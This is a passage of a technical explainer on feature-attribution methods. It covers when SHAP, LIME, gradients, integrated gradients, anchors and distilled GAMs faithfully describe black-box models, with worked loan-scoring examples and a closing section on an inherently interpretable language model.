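The envelope reveals interactions. For each neighbour, the provider varies that person's age across the region while holding the other features fixed, and records the model's output as a curve. The provider then shifts each curve vertically until it passes through that neighbour's point in the SHAP plot, and draws the dotted lines along the highest and lowest curves. In an additive model, all the shifted curves coincide, so the envelope has no width. In the example above, a person with $x_1 = a$ has the shifted curve $2a - x_1$. If $a$ ranges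 from −1 to 1 in the group, the envelope is 4 units wide everywhere, although the SHAP values span only 2 units. The reader could tell from the card that the rising line should not be interpreted as the effect of $x_1$.

Günther and colleagues trained three kinds of models on a public heart-disease dataset. The first, 300 boosted trees with one split each, is a GAM, and its SHAP values lay on a curve that matched the change in prediction. The second, a random forest of 100 trees of unlimited depth, gave a card with a very wide envelope. For the third, 100 boosted trees of depth 3, the envelope for age was narrow for one patient and wide for another. How well a SHAP plot describes the model can therefore depend on the patient.

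The region can also be less local than the word "similar" suggests. On one card, the "similar" patients are men aged 29 to 62 with cholesterol levels from 157 to 325. The envelope covers only the 50 neighbours and need not hold for other patients in the box. A smaller region would make an additive approximation more accurate but leave fewer patients for estimating the curves.

A card could also guarantee that each SHAP value stays within a given tolerance throughout the region. For models with outputs between 0 and 1, Günther and colleagues prove that this makes SHAP informative, in the sense of their 2025 paper, if the region has positive probability and the tolerances add up to less than either the prediction or one minus the prediction. The earlier paper had no such result for SHAP. The requirement is modest, though. With a prediction of 0.5, tolerances that add up to 0.49 meet it, and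 they allow the model's output to vary between 0.01 and 0.99 within the region.

Another of their cards advises a rejected loan applicant to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. It adds that the advice remains valid if the savings grow, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account, and that a change of job might alter the decision. Günther and colleagues could read these limits directly from the model because it was a single decision tree. A provider with a large ensemble would have to search for the limits.

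They suggest that cards could help providers meet Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for professional users to interpret their output. They have not tested whether the cards help people avoid mistakes, and leave this to future user studies.

### Measuring the interactions directly

Bordt and von Luxburg estimate every component of the interventional Shapley-GAM and calculate the average order of the components, weighted by their absolute size:

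$$\text{average degree} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{S \ne \emptyset} |S|\,|f_S(X_S)|\Bigr]}{\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{S \ne \emptyset} |f_S(X_S)|\Bigr]}.$$

A GAM has an average degree of 1, and the product $x_1x_2$ has an average degree of 2. (Their printed formula also includes the constant $f_\emptyset$, which would give most GAMs a degree below 1.)

They compared the average degree with accuracy for four classifiers: a GAM without interactions, gradient boosted trees, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier. The tasks were to predict commuting times and incomes from census data, credit risk from German bank records, and the species of iris flowers. The GAM was fairly accurate on every task. On the more complex datasets, some model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate. But some classifiers had a higher degree of interaction than seemed necessary for accuracy.

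The clearest case was the nearest-neighbour classifier, which had a very high degree of interaction and tended to be less accurate than the GAM. One can still explain its predictions by showing the past cases behind them, but this explanation becomes less simple as the number of neighbours grows. Bordt and von Luxburg chose that number by cross-validation. It was 1 for the flowers, 30 for incomes and 80 for commuting times, and a list of 80 cases is too long to explain much.

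The average degree also differs from the distance to a GAM. For example, a model of ten independent features with values 1 and −1 could be the sum of $x_1$ and 100 different three-way products, each multiplied by 0.01. The absolute sizes of the interactions add up to 1, the same as the main effect, so the average degree is $(1 + 3)/2 = 2$, as high as for the pure interaction $x_1x_2$. But many of the small interactions cancel, and together they account for only 1% of the variance of the output. For most purposes, a reader could treat this model as additive.

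The components are also difficult to estimate. The value function is an average over background rows, and a component of order $k$ is an alternating sum of $2^k$ such averages, each with its own sampling error. Bordt and von Luxburg tested estimation on checkerboard functions, whose decomposition contains just one interaction, using ten features and between 100 and 1,000,000 rows for each average. With too few rows, the estimates contained spurious lower-order effects. For a three-dimensional checkerboard, these disappeared as the number of rows grew, and the estimate became precise. For a seven-dimensional one, the estimates reliably showed that a high-order interaction existed, but a precise estimate would have needed an impractical number of rows.

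The same problem appeared with a trained nearest-neighbour classifier of commuting times, where averaging over 500 rows produced spurious interactions of orders 4 and 5. With 5,000 rows, the overall results were almost the same as with all 133,549, although the estimates of many small interactions were still imprecise. Since the average degree adds up absolute values, errors in hundreds of small components accumulate and can make a model appear less additive than it is.

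### Training an additive model to imitate the black box

One can also train a GAM on the black box's predictions and measure how closely its outputs match them. This is a form of distillation, in which a simpler "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher". Earlier work had distilled black boxes into decision trees. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2018) proposed additive students, with curves built from splines or boosted trees and optional terms for pairs of features.

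Tan and colleagues compared these students with other ways of obtaining one curve per feature. One was to sum partial dependence plots. Another was to average the SHAP values of all applicants with the same value of a feature, which gives the additive model $g$ from the scatter bound. The score $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$ shows how the results can differ. If income and savings are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.3, as before, the methods give:

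| Method | Income curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | $x_1$ | 4.36 |
| Averaged SHAP values | $x_1 + 0.3\,(x_1^2 - 1)$ | 3.31 |
| GAM trained on the predictions | $x_1 + 0.55\,(x_1^2 - 1)$ | 3.04 |

The savings curves have the same form, and each model also has a constant of 0.6. The squared scatter bound for the averaged SHAP values is 3.64, which is fairly close to the actual error here. The trained GAM has the smallest error because training minimises that error. But even this GAM leaves about 44% of the variance of the score unexplained, so any single set of curves describes the black box poorly.

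On real tasks, Tan and colleagues likewise found that distilled students were generally the most accurate additive explanations. Explanations that included interactions, such as trees, tended to be even more accurate. In their user study, however, machine learning practitioners could use the additive explanations better than the non-additive ones. A GAM that imitates a black box imperfectly may therefore be more useful than a better imitation that people find hard to use.

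Enouen and Liu test whether to trust SHAP by checking whether a GAM matches the black box's accuracy or its predictions. If it does not, either someone could train a better GAM or SHAP is probably oversimplifying the black box.

They report the following results, which are accuracies except for bicycle rentals. The bicycle figures are squared errors as a share of the variance, so lower is better.

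| Task | Black box | GAM of order 1 | GAM with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly bicycle rentals (error) | 6.59% | 17.4% | 6.23% |
| Tree cover, 7 species | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Bird photographs, 200 species | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |
| Bird photographs, 37 families | 81.8% | 53.7% | 66.8% |

On the rentals and tree cover datasets, a GAM with low-order interactions was slightly better than the neural network, but a GAM without interactions was clearly worse. Ordinary SHAP values therefore fail the test on both. The results also support Rudin's position, since someone who has an equally accurate GAM with a few readable interactions may not need the network.

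For the birds, the black box was an image-recognition network, and the features were patches of the photograph. The GAM of order 1 added up contributions from single patches. The GAM in the last column allowed interactions within blocks of three by three patches, but it did hardly better than the one with two-by-two blocks (45.8% for species and 66.3% for families). Enouen and Liu conclude that matching the network requires interactions between distant patches or among more patches, though they concede that a different GAM architecture might narrow the gap.

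### What equal accuracy can show

Comparing accuracy can miss a difference between a GAM and a black box, because two models can be right equally often for different reasons. Suppose half of all borrowers default. One feature, $x_1$, and the product of two others, $x_2x_3$, each predict the outcome correctly for 80% of borrowers, and their errors are independent. A GAM that uses $x_1$ and a black box that uses $x_2x_3$ are equally accurate, and more training would not reveal a difference because no model of these three features can do better. But the black box is a pure interaction, and the two models' predictions differ for 32% of borrowers.

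The figures for bicycle rentals are similarly inconclusive. The network has an error of 6.59% and the GAM with interactions 6.23%. If Enouen and Liu measured both errors on the same data, the mean squared difference between the two models' predictions could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 26% of the variance. The upper limit, $(\sqrt{0.0659} + \sqrt{0.0623})^2$, would require one model to predict too high whenever the other predicted too low. Two well-trained models are unlikely to differ this much, but only a direct comparison of their predictions can show how much they do differ.

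A large gap in accuracy is stronger evidence, because it guarantees that the models disagree. If the bird classifiers were tested on the same photographs, the network and the GAM of order 1 must have identified different species in at least 31.8% of them. This still does not prove that the network is far from every GAM, since a better-trained GAM might come closer. Nor does the gap show that SHAP values lose accuracy, since they add up to the network's output for every photograph. Enouen and Liu write that the simplification of SHAP throws away at least 20 percentage points of accuracy, but the gap measures the accuracy lost by replacing the network with fixed functions of single patches.

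Comparing the GAM's predictions with the black box's fills the gap in the logic, provided that the comparison covers the kinds of rows interventional SHAP uses. Some of those rows are unrealistic, so the lender should train and test the GAM on unrealistic rows as well as realistic ones. If the GAM is within 5 points of the black box on all these rows, the argument behind Theorem 10 shows that every interventional SHAP value is within 10 points of the GAM's centred curve. In practice the lender can check only a sample of rows, so the guarantee depends on how well the sample represents the rest.

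Observational SHAP, the version that Enouen and Liu study, has no such guarantee, because it can fail to recover even a model that is exactly additive.

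## Do other explanation methods correspond to interpretable models?

The recovery theorem connects Shapley values with additive models. Gradients and LIME, two other widely used explanation methods, correspond to linear models, which are simpler.

### Gradients

A gradient explanation lists the slope of the model's output with respect to each feature at the applicant's row. For a linear score, these slopes are the weights, which are the same for every applicant. The applicant's prediction then gives the constant, so a single explanation and its prediction determine the whole model.

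The correspondence fails as soon as the model is slightly nonlinear. Suppose the score is $2 \times \text{income} + 0.01 \sin(1000 \times \text{income})$. It never differs from $2 \times \text{income}$ by more than 0.01, but its slope ranges from −8 to 12. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative if the outsider knows only that the model is differentiable and stays within some small distance of a linear function, meaning that the gradient does not reduce the complexity of the set of possible models. SHAP handles this example much better. Because the score is additive, the SHAP value of income is within 0.02 of what it would be without the sine term.

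Step functions cause the opposite problem. In the earlier example, where the score jumps by 15 points at an income of $30,000, the gradient is zero for an applicant who earns $29,900, even though another $100 would raise the score by 15 points. Decision trees are also step functions, so a gradient of zero rules out only the trees that split exactly at one of the applicant's values. Günther and colleagues show that excluding these trees doesn't change the complexity of the class of depth-3 trees.

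Gradients become informative when the slope cannot change quickly. Suppose the slope is 2 points per thousand dollars at the applicant's income, and the lender guarantees that it changes by at most 0.1 for each additional thousand. A $5,000 raise then adds 10 points, give or take 1.25. Limiting only the slope's size is not enough, because a slope between −3 and 3 could still change sign right next to the applicant. But if the lender limits the slope's size everywhere, the limit on how fast it changes only has to hold near the applicant. Gradients would also distinguish lenders A and B, which had the same SHAP explanations in the earlier example, because their gradients at an income of 50 are 1 and −1.

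### LIME

LIME fits a linear model to the black box, but usually not in the original features. For tabular data, it divides each feature's range into four bins at the quartiles and generates random rows. For each row and feature, it records whether the row falls in the same bin as the applicant. It then fits a weighted linear regression of the black box's output on these yes-or-no variables and reports the coefficients. Rows near the applicant get more weight, and a setting called the bandwidth controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.

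Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, calculated the coefficients for a linear model with weights $w_j$. They assumed that LIME draws each feature independently from a normal distribution and that the regression has no penalty on large coefficients. With many random rows, their formula amounts to

$$\beta_j = w_j\,\bigl(m_j^{\text{in}} - m_j^{\text{out}}\bigr),$$

where $m_j^{\text{in}}$ is the weighted average of feature $j$ among rows in the applicant's box, and $m_j^{\text{out}}$ is the weighted average among the other rows. The coefficient is the difference in average output between these two groups. The other features do not affect it because they have the same average in both.

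LIME therefore gives a coefficient of zero to any feature that a linear model ignores. For the other features, it multiplies the weight by a factor that differs between features. For the score $10x_1 - 10x_2$ and one input, Garreau and von Luxburg obtained coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two weights have the same size. When they reduced the bandwidth from 1 to 0.53, the second coefficient became zero.

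The formula can even give a coefficient the wrong sign. Let the score be $10x_1 + 10x_2$, where income and savings are in standard deviations from the average, and take an applicant with $x = (1, 0.5)$. The coefficients are:

| Bandwidth | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 16.9 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 11.4 | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 9.2 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.2 | −1.1 |

The gradient for this applicant is 10 for both features, and the SHAP values are 10 and 5. The applicant's savings are near the top of their box, which runs from 0 to 0.67. With a small bandwidth, rows just above the box get far more weight than rows well below it, so average savings are higher outside the box than inside, and $m_j^{\text{in}} - m_j^{\text{out}}$ is negative.

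The default LIME software avoids this problem. Its weights depend only on how many boxes a row shares with the applicant, so they do not change the averages inside or outside a box. Without a penalty, the coefficients are those in the first row of the table, whatever the bandwidth. A second paper by Garreau and von Luxburg, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), analyses this default version. It confirms that LIME's explanations of linear models are proportional to the model's weights, but finds that LIME can produce misleading artifacts for models that divide the inputs into regions, such as trees.

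We can apply the same calculation to a GAM by replacing $w_jx_j$ with the component function $g_j(x_j)$. The coefficient becomes the average height of the curve inside the applicant's box minus its average height outside. The default version therefore reduces each curve to four numbers, one for each quartile. If the income curve jumps in the middle of a box, applicants on both sides of the jump get the same coefficient, whereas SHAP would recover the jump exactly.

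LIME's linear model is also generally inaccurate at the applicant's own row, even when the black box is linear. For an additive black box, LIME's model predicts the weighted average output over the applicant's boxes instead of the applicant's score. Unlike SHAP values and the average prediction, LIME's coefficients and constant therefore need not add up to the black box's prediction.

For text, LIME deletes words instead of using quartiles. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) considers models that are linear in TF-IDF values, which measure how characteristic each word is of a document. With the default settings, LIME gives each word a coefficient of about 1.36 times its weight in the model times its TF-IDF value. The constant is the same for all words, so LIME ranks them by how much they contribute to the linear score.

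C-LIME, a variant of LIME that doesn't use boxes, adds normally distributed noise to the applicant's features and fits a linear regression to the model's outputs. SmoothGrad averages the model's gradients over the same noisy inputs. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that when the model is linear, both methods return its weights, scaled by the same factor for every feature.

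### Fitting a simple model to a neighbourhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, describe eight explanation methods as versions of one procedure. The procedure creates altered copies of the applicant's row, which form a "neighbourhood", and finds the linear model $g$ that best matches the black box $f$ on them. Some methods compare the outputs of $f$ and $g$, and others compare their gradients. The last column shows what each method returns for a linear model with weights $w_i$:

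| Method | Altered rows | What it matches | Explanation of a linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Normal noise added | Outputs | $w_i$ |
| SmoothGrad | Normal noise added | Gradients | $w_i$ |
| Gradient | Noise shrinking to zero | Gradients | $w_i$ |
| Integrated gradients | Whole row scaled by a factor from 0 to 1 | Gradients | $w_i x_i$ |
| Gradient × input | Whole row scaled by a factor close to 1 | Gradients | $w_i x_i$ |
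| LIME | Random features set to zero, exponential weights | Outputs | $w_i x_i$ |
| Kernel SHAP | Random features set to zero, Shapley weights | Outputs | $w_i x_i$ |
| Occlusion | One feature at a time | Outputs | $w_i x_i$ |

This version of LIME sets features to zero and does not use quartile boxes. Kernel SHAP also uses a reference row of zeros instead of averaging over a background dataset.

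Han and colleagues tested the last column with a linear regression that predicts life expectancy from 20 features of a country. They explained 100 predictions, and the results matched the theory. In their view, methods that return $w_ix_i$ fail to recover the model, and for continuous features they recommend the methods that add noise.

But $w_i x_i$ is the height of the feature's component function, measured from its value at zero. Enouen and Liu argue that SHAP should return this height and that it is a mistake to test SHAP as a measure of sensitivity. In an additive model, differentiating the SHAP curve gives the slope. This does not work when features interact. For $x_1x_2$ with independent features that average zero, the SHAP value of the first feature is $\tfrac12x_1x_2$. Its slope in $x_1$ is $\tfrac12x_2$, half of the model's slope.

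Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let $d(f, \mathcal G)$ be the smallest worst-case error that any model in the readable class $\mathcal G$ can achieve over all inputs. An explanation may fit one neighbourhood well, but there is always another on which its worst error is at least $d(f, \mathcal G)$. For example, let $f(x) = x^2$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, and let $\mathcal G$ contain all straight lines. The best line is the constant ½, with a worst squared error of ¼. The tangent at 0 fits almost perfectly near 0, but its squared error at $x = 1$ is 1.

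The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of $d(f, \mathcal G)$. If every line has a squared error of at least ¼ somewhere, so does the line the explanation method chose. The second neighbourhood can be far from the applicant, so the theorem is no reason to reject an explanation used only for nearby inputs. The theorem also sets no limit when the black box belongs to $\mathcal G$, since $d(f, \mathcal G)$ is then zero.

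The theorem helps explain why methods disagree. Han and colleagues tested whether each method could identify unimportant features of a neural network's input. The methods that scale features or set them to zero did best when the supposedly unimportant features were set to zero, but gradients and SmoothGrad did best when noise was added instead. A benchmark based on one kind of alteration therefore favours the methods that use that kind.

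### Whether SHAP is a local approximation

Han and colleagues classify Kernel SHAP as a local approximation of the black box. Bordt and von Luxburg cite their paper but write that Shapley values "do not perform any kind of local function approximation". Both sides have a point, because they mean different things by "local".

Kernel SHAP fits a linear function, but to subsets of one applicant's features, as in the least-squares result. Han and colleagues' formula shows this, because it compares the black box's output for the altered row with a linear function of the yes-or-no variables that record which features the method kept. An altered row can be very different from the applicant's, especially if the method has replaced most of the features.

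Suppose an applicant earns $40,000, and the reference row has an income of $50,000. The lender changes the score of everyone who earns between $40,100 and $45,000. No row in the SHAP calculation has such an income, so the applicant's SHAP values stay the same. C-LIME, which uses similar incomes, would give a different explanation. If SHAP instead averages over many background rows, the change affects the result through background applicants with those incomes, but they have no more influence than the same number of applicants who earn $200,000.

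SHAP is therefore local in that it fits a separate function for each applicant, but it does not approximate the model's behaviour for similar applicants.

### Small trees and rules

Decision trees are another common kind of glassbox. In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and Mansour (2024) study when a shallow tree can approximate a complex yes-or-no decision. Each step of the tree tests a condition from a fixed set, such as whether income exceeds some threshold. They prove that if there is even a weak guarantee on how deep the approximating trees must be, then some fixed depth is enough for every population and every level of accuracy.

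Suppose a lender approves everyone who earns more than $40,000 and has missed fewer than three payments. A tree of depth 2 reproduces this rule exactly. If the lender instead approves applicants whose income rank in the population is higher than their savings rank, the boundary between approval and rejection is a diagonal. The tree cannot reproduce it exactly because it can only compare one feature at a time with a threshold.

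If the two ranks are independent, a small tree still works well. A tree of depth 5 can divide incomes into 16 equal bands and use one savings threshold in each, which gives the wrong decision for only 1.6% of applicants. Each additional level halves the error. But a tree of fixed depth can fail when each applicant's two ranks are almost equal, with half the applicants just above the diagonal and half just below. The tree divides them into a limited number of rectangles. If the applicants are spread finely enough along the diagonal, most rectangles contain about as many approvals as rejections, and the tree does hardly better than random guessing. No fixed depth can therefore guarantee an error of 49% or less for every population.

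Boosting, which combines many weak classifiers into a strong one, can turn slight accuracy on every population into perfect accuracy. Suppose that for every population, some tree of depth 3 beats a coin toss by at least a fixed margin. If the set of questions is simple enough, a majority vote among a fixed number of such trees is then correct for every applicant. A single deeper tree can contain all their questions and output the majority vote. A lender with one stable population needs accuracy only on that population, so a small tree may be a good approximation even without a general guarantee. The lender would have to check it again if the population changed.

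The closest post-hoc counterpart to a tree is an anchor, a rule such as "income above $40,000 and fewer than three missed payments". The rule must cover the applicant, and its precision is the share of all people it covers who get the same decision as the applicant. In a decision tree, the conditions on the path to the applicant's leaf form an anchor with a precision of 100%, but the anchor method may not return this path. If a tree first splits on home ownership and then approves incomes above $40,000 in both branches, "income above $40,000" also has a precision of 100%, even though it leaves out the first split.

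A short list of perfect anchors that together cover everyone would itself be a glassbox for the lender's decisions. An outsider learns something from just one, even if the model could be a tree of any depth. Suppose the anchor covers 10% of the population. Before the explanation, the possible models can fit any random labels for a sample of other applicants, so their complexity is 1. Afterward, they cannot fit labels that contradict the anchor, which are half of the labels for applicants the anchor covers, so their complexity falls to 0.95.

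Günther and colleagues prove that an imperfect anchor does not reduce the complexity at all for such trees. Even at 99% precision, any finite sample of applicants whom the rule covers could all be exceptions, because a deep tree can put a tiny exception around each of them and adjust its decisions elsewhere to restore the precision. People in this group still learn from the anchor that 99 in 100 of them get the same decision, which most would find useful. The definition does not count this kind of information, just as it did not count the average prediction in the earlier result on SHAP. Anchors become informative by the definition when the outsider knows that the tree is shallow.

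### How methods remove features and share interactions

Two frameworks from December 2024 describe a large family of attribution methods by a few choices. Gevaert and Saeys describe each method by which aspect of the model's behaviour it explains, how it removes features, and how it combines the results. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) arranges similar choices along two axes. The first is how much the feature distribution influences the explanation, which increases from the baseline value function to the interventional and then the observational one. The second is how much of each interaction a feature receives.

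On the second axis, a "pure" effect is the change in output when we reveal the feature before all others, which is its main effect $f_i$. A "full" effect is the change when we reveal the feature last, which is its main effect plus every interaction that involves it. Shapley values are "partial" effects because they split each interaction equally among the features involved.

These methods give different results for the applicant whose income seemed not to matter. Income had a main effect of 0.4 and an interaction of −0.8 with savings, so its pure effect is 0.4, its Shapley value is 0 and its full effect is −0.4. Depending on which of these three reasonable methods is used, the applicant would be told that a high income helped, made no difference or hurt.

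The table places some common methods in this scheme:

| Method | What it explains | How it removes features | Share of each interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence, centred | One prediction | Interventional | None |
| Kernel SHAP | One prediction | Interventional | Equal share |
| Observational SHAP | One prediction | Observational | Equal share |
| Occlusion | One prediction | Baseline | All |
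| Shapley effects | Variance of the predictions | Observational | Equal share |
| SAGE | Error on a dataset | Observational | Equal share |
| Permutation importance | Error on a dataset | Interventional | All |
| Leave one feature out | Error on a dataset | Retraining without it | All |

A GAM has no interactions to divide among features under the baseline or interventional value function, so partial dependence and occlusion recover its component functions just as SHAP does. Occlusion also takes much less computation, since it needs only one extra evaluation of the model per feature. Recovering a GAM's components is therefore not a reason to prefer Shapley values to these methods. The advantage of Shapley values is that they still add up to the difference between the prediction and the average when there are interactions. For the applicant above, that difference is −1.7, whereas the pure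 effects of income and savings add up to −0.9 and the full effects to −2.5.

Methods that explain the error on a dataset return one number per feature, so they cannot recover a curve. For a GAM, that number can still have a simple meaning. For example, permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among the applicants and measures how much the error rises. If we use squared error and the model's errors are unpredictable from the features, the expected increase is twice the variance of that feature's component function.

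The framework of Fumagalli and colleagues also includes gradient-based methods. They prove that if the model equals its Taylor series around the reference row, each component of the baseline decomposition is the sum of the Taylor terms that involve exactly the features in that component. For $f = x_1^2x_2$ and a reference row of zeros, the series has only one term, which involves both features, so the function is a pure interaction. Shapley values give each feature half of it. Integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a straight line from the reference row to the applicant, give two thirds to the first feature and one third to the second.

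The two methods agree when there are no interactions. For a smooth GAM and a reference row $r$, integrated gradients are

$$(x_j - r_j)\int_0^1 g_j'\bigl(r_j + t(x_j - r_j)\bigr)\,dt = g_j(x_j) - g_j(r_j),$$

which is the component function up to a constant. This gives integrated gradients a recovery result for GAMs as well as for linear models. It fails for step functions, as plain gradients do.

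### Language models

The debate over glassboxes has now reached language models. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters from the developer Guide Labs. They trained it to support three kinds of explanation, each with a post-hoc analogue:

| Question | Explanation built into Steerling-8B | Post-hoc analogue |
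|---|---|---|
| Which input words mattered? | Change in the output after masking each word | Gradients, occlusion, SHAP |
| Which concepts mattered? | Contributions of labelled concepts, plus a remainder | Probes, sparse autoencoders |
| Which training texts are similar? | Texts with the most similar internal representations | Influence functions |

Madsen and colleagues concede that post-hoc methods can succeed, but argue that ordinary training doesn't guarantee that they will. For example, a probe, which is a classifier trained to detect a concept from the model's internal activations, can succeed even if the model never uses that information. Sparse autoencoders break the activations down into simpler features, but they cite work in which different random seeds produced different features. Occlusion and SHAP replace words with values that may never have appeared in the model's training.

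Madsen and colleagues define an explanation as faithful if it predicts how the output changes when someone edits the input or a concept, and if the edit is of a kind that the model was trained on. They do not prove that any built-in explanation is equivalent to its post-hoc analogue.

Two close correspondences nevertheless follow from their definitions. The built-in score for an input word uses the occlusion formula, $\ell(x) - \ell(x_{\setminus i})$, where $\ell$ is the model's score for the output word and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text with word $i$ masked. The difference is in the model, which Guide Labs trained to fill in masked words, so its training included many texts with words missing. This training also makes SHAP values computed by masking words more meaningful.

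However, the built-in score still handles interactions the way occlusion does. Suppose an output's score is 3 if the text contains "excellent" or "superb" and 0 otherwise. In a text with both words, masking only one of them leaves the score at 3, so both get an attribution of 0. SHAP would give each word 1.5.

The concept explanation corresponds even more closely to a GAM. Just before its output, Steerling-8B adds up the contributions of the concepts and a remainder:

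$$\ell = \sum_c \phi_c + \rho.$$

If we treat the concepts and the remainder as the players and remove a player by setting its contribution to zero, the Shapley value of each concept is exactly its built-in contribution $\phi_c$. The post-hoc and built-in explanations coincide because this part of the model is additive. The network that turns text into concepts is not additive, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand all of it. A concept's label can also be incomplete. In their example, a concept labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender, so its contribution would be numerically exact but still mislead a reader.

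Their evidence mostly concerns how much interpretability weakens a model. They trained models of two types, with and without the concept layer, using amounts of computation that varied a thousandfold. They report that the layer reduced performance slightly, that this reduction did not grow with scale, and that their measures of interpretability improved. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The developer produced these results and also defined the interpretability measures. The results suggest that a language model can have built-in explanations without becoming much weaker, but they do not show how often post-hoc explanations of an ordinary language model would be wrong.
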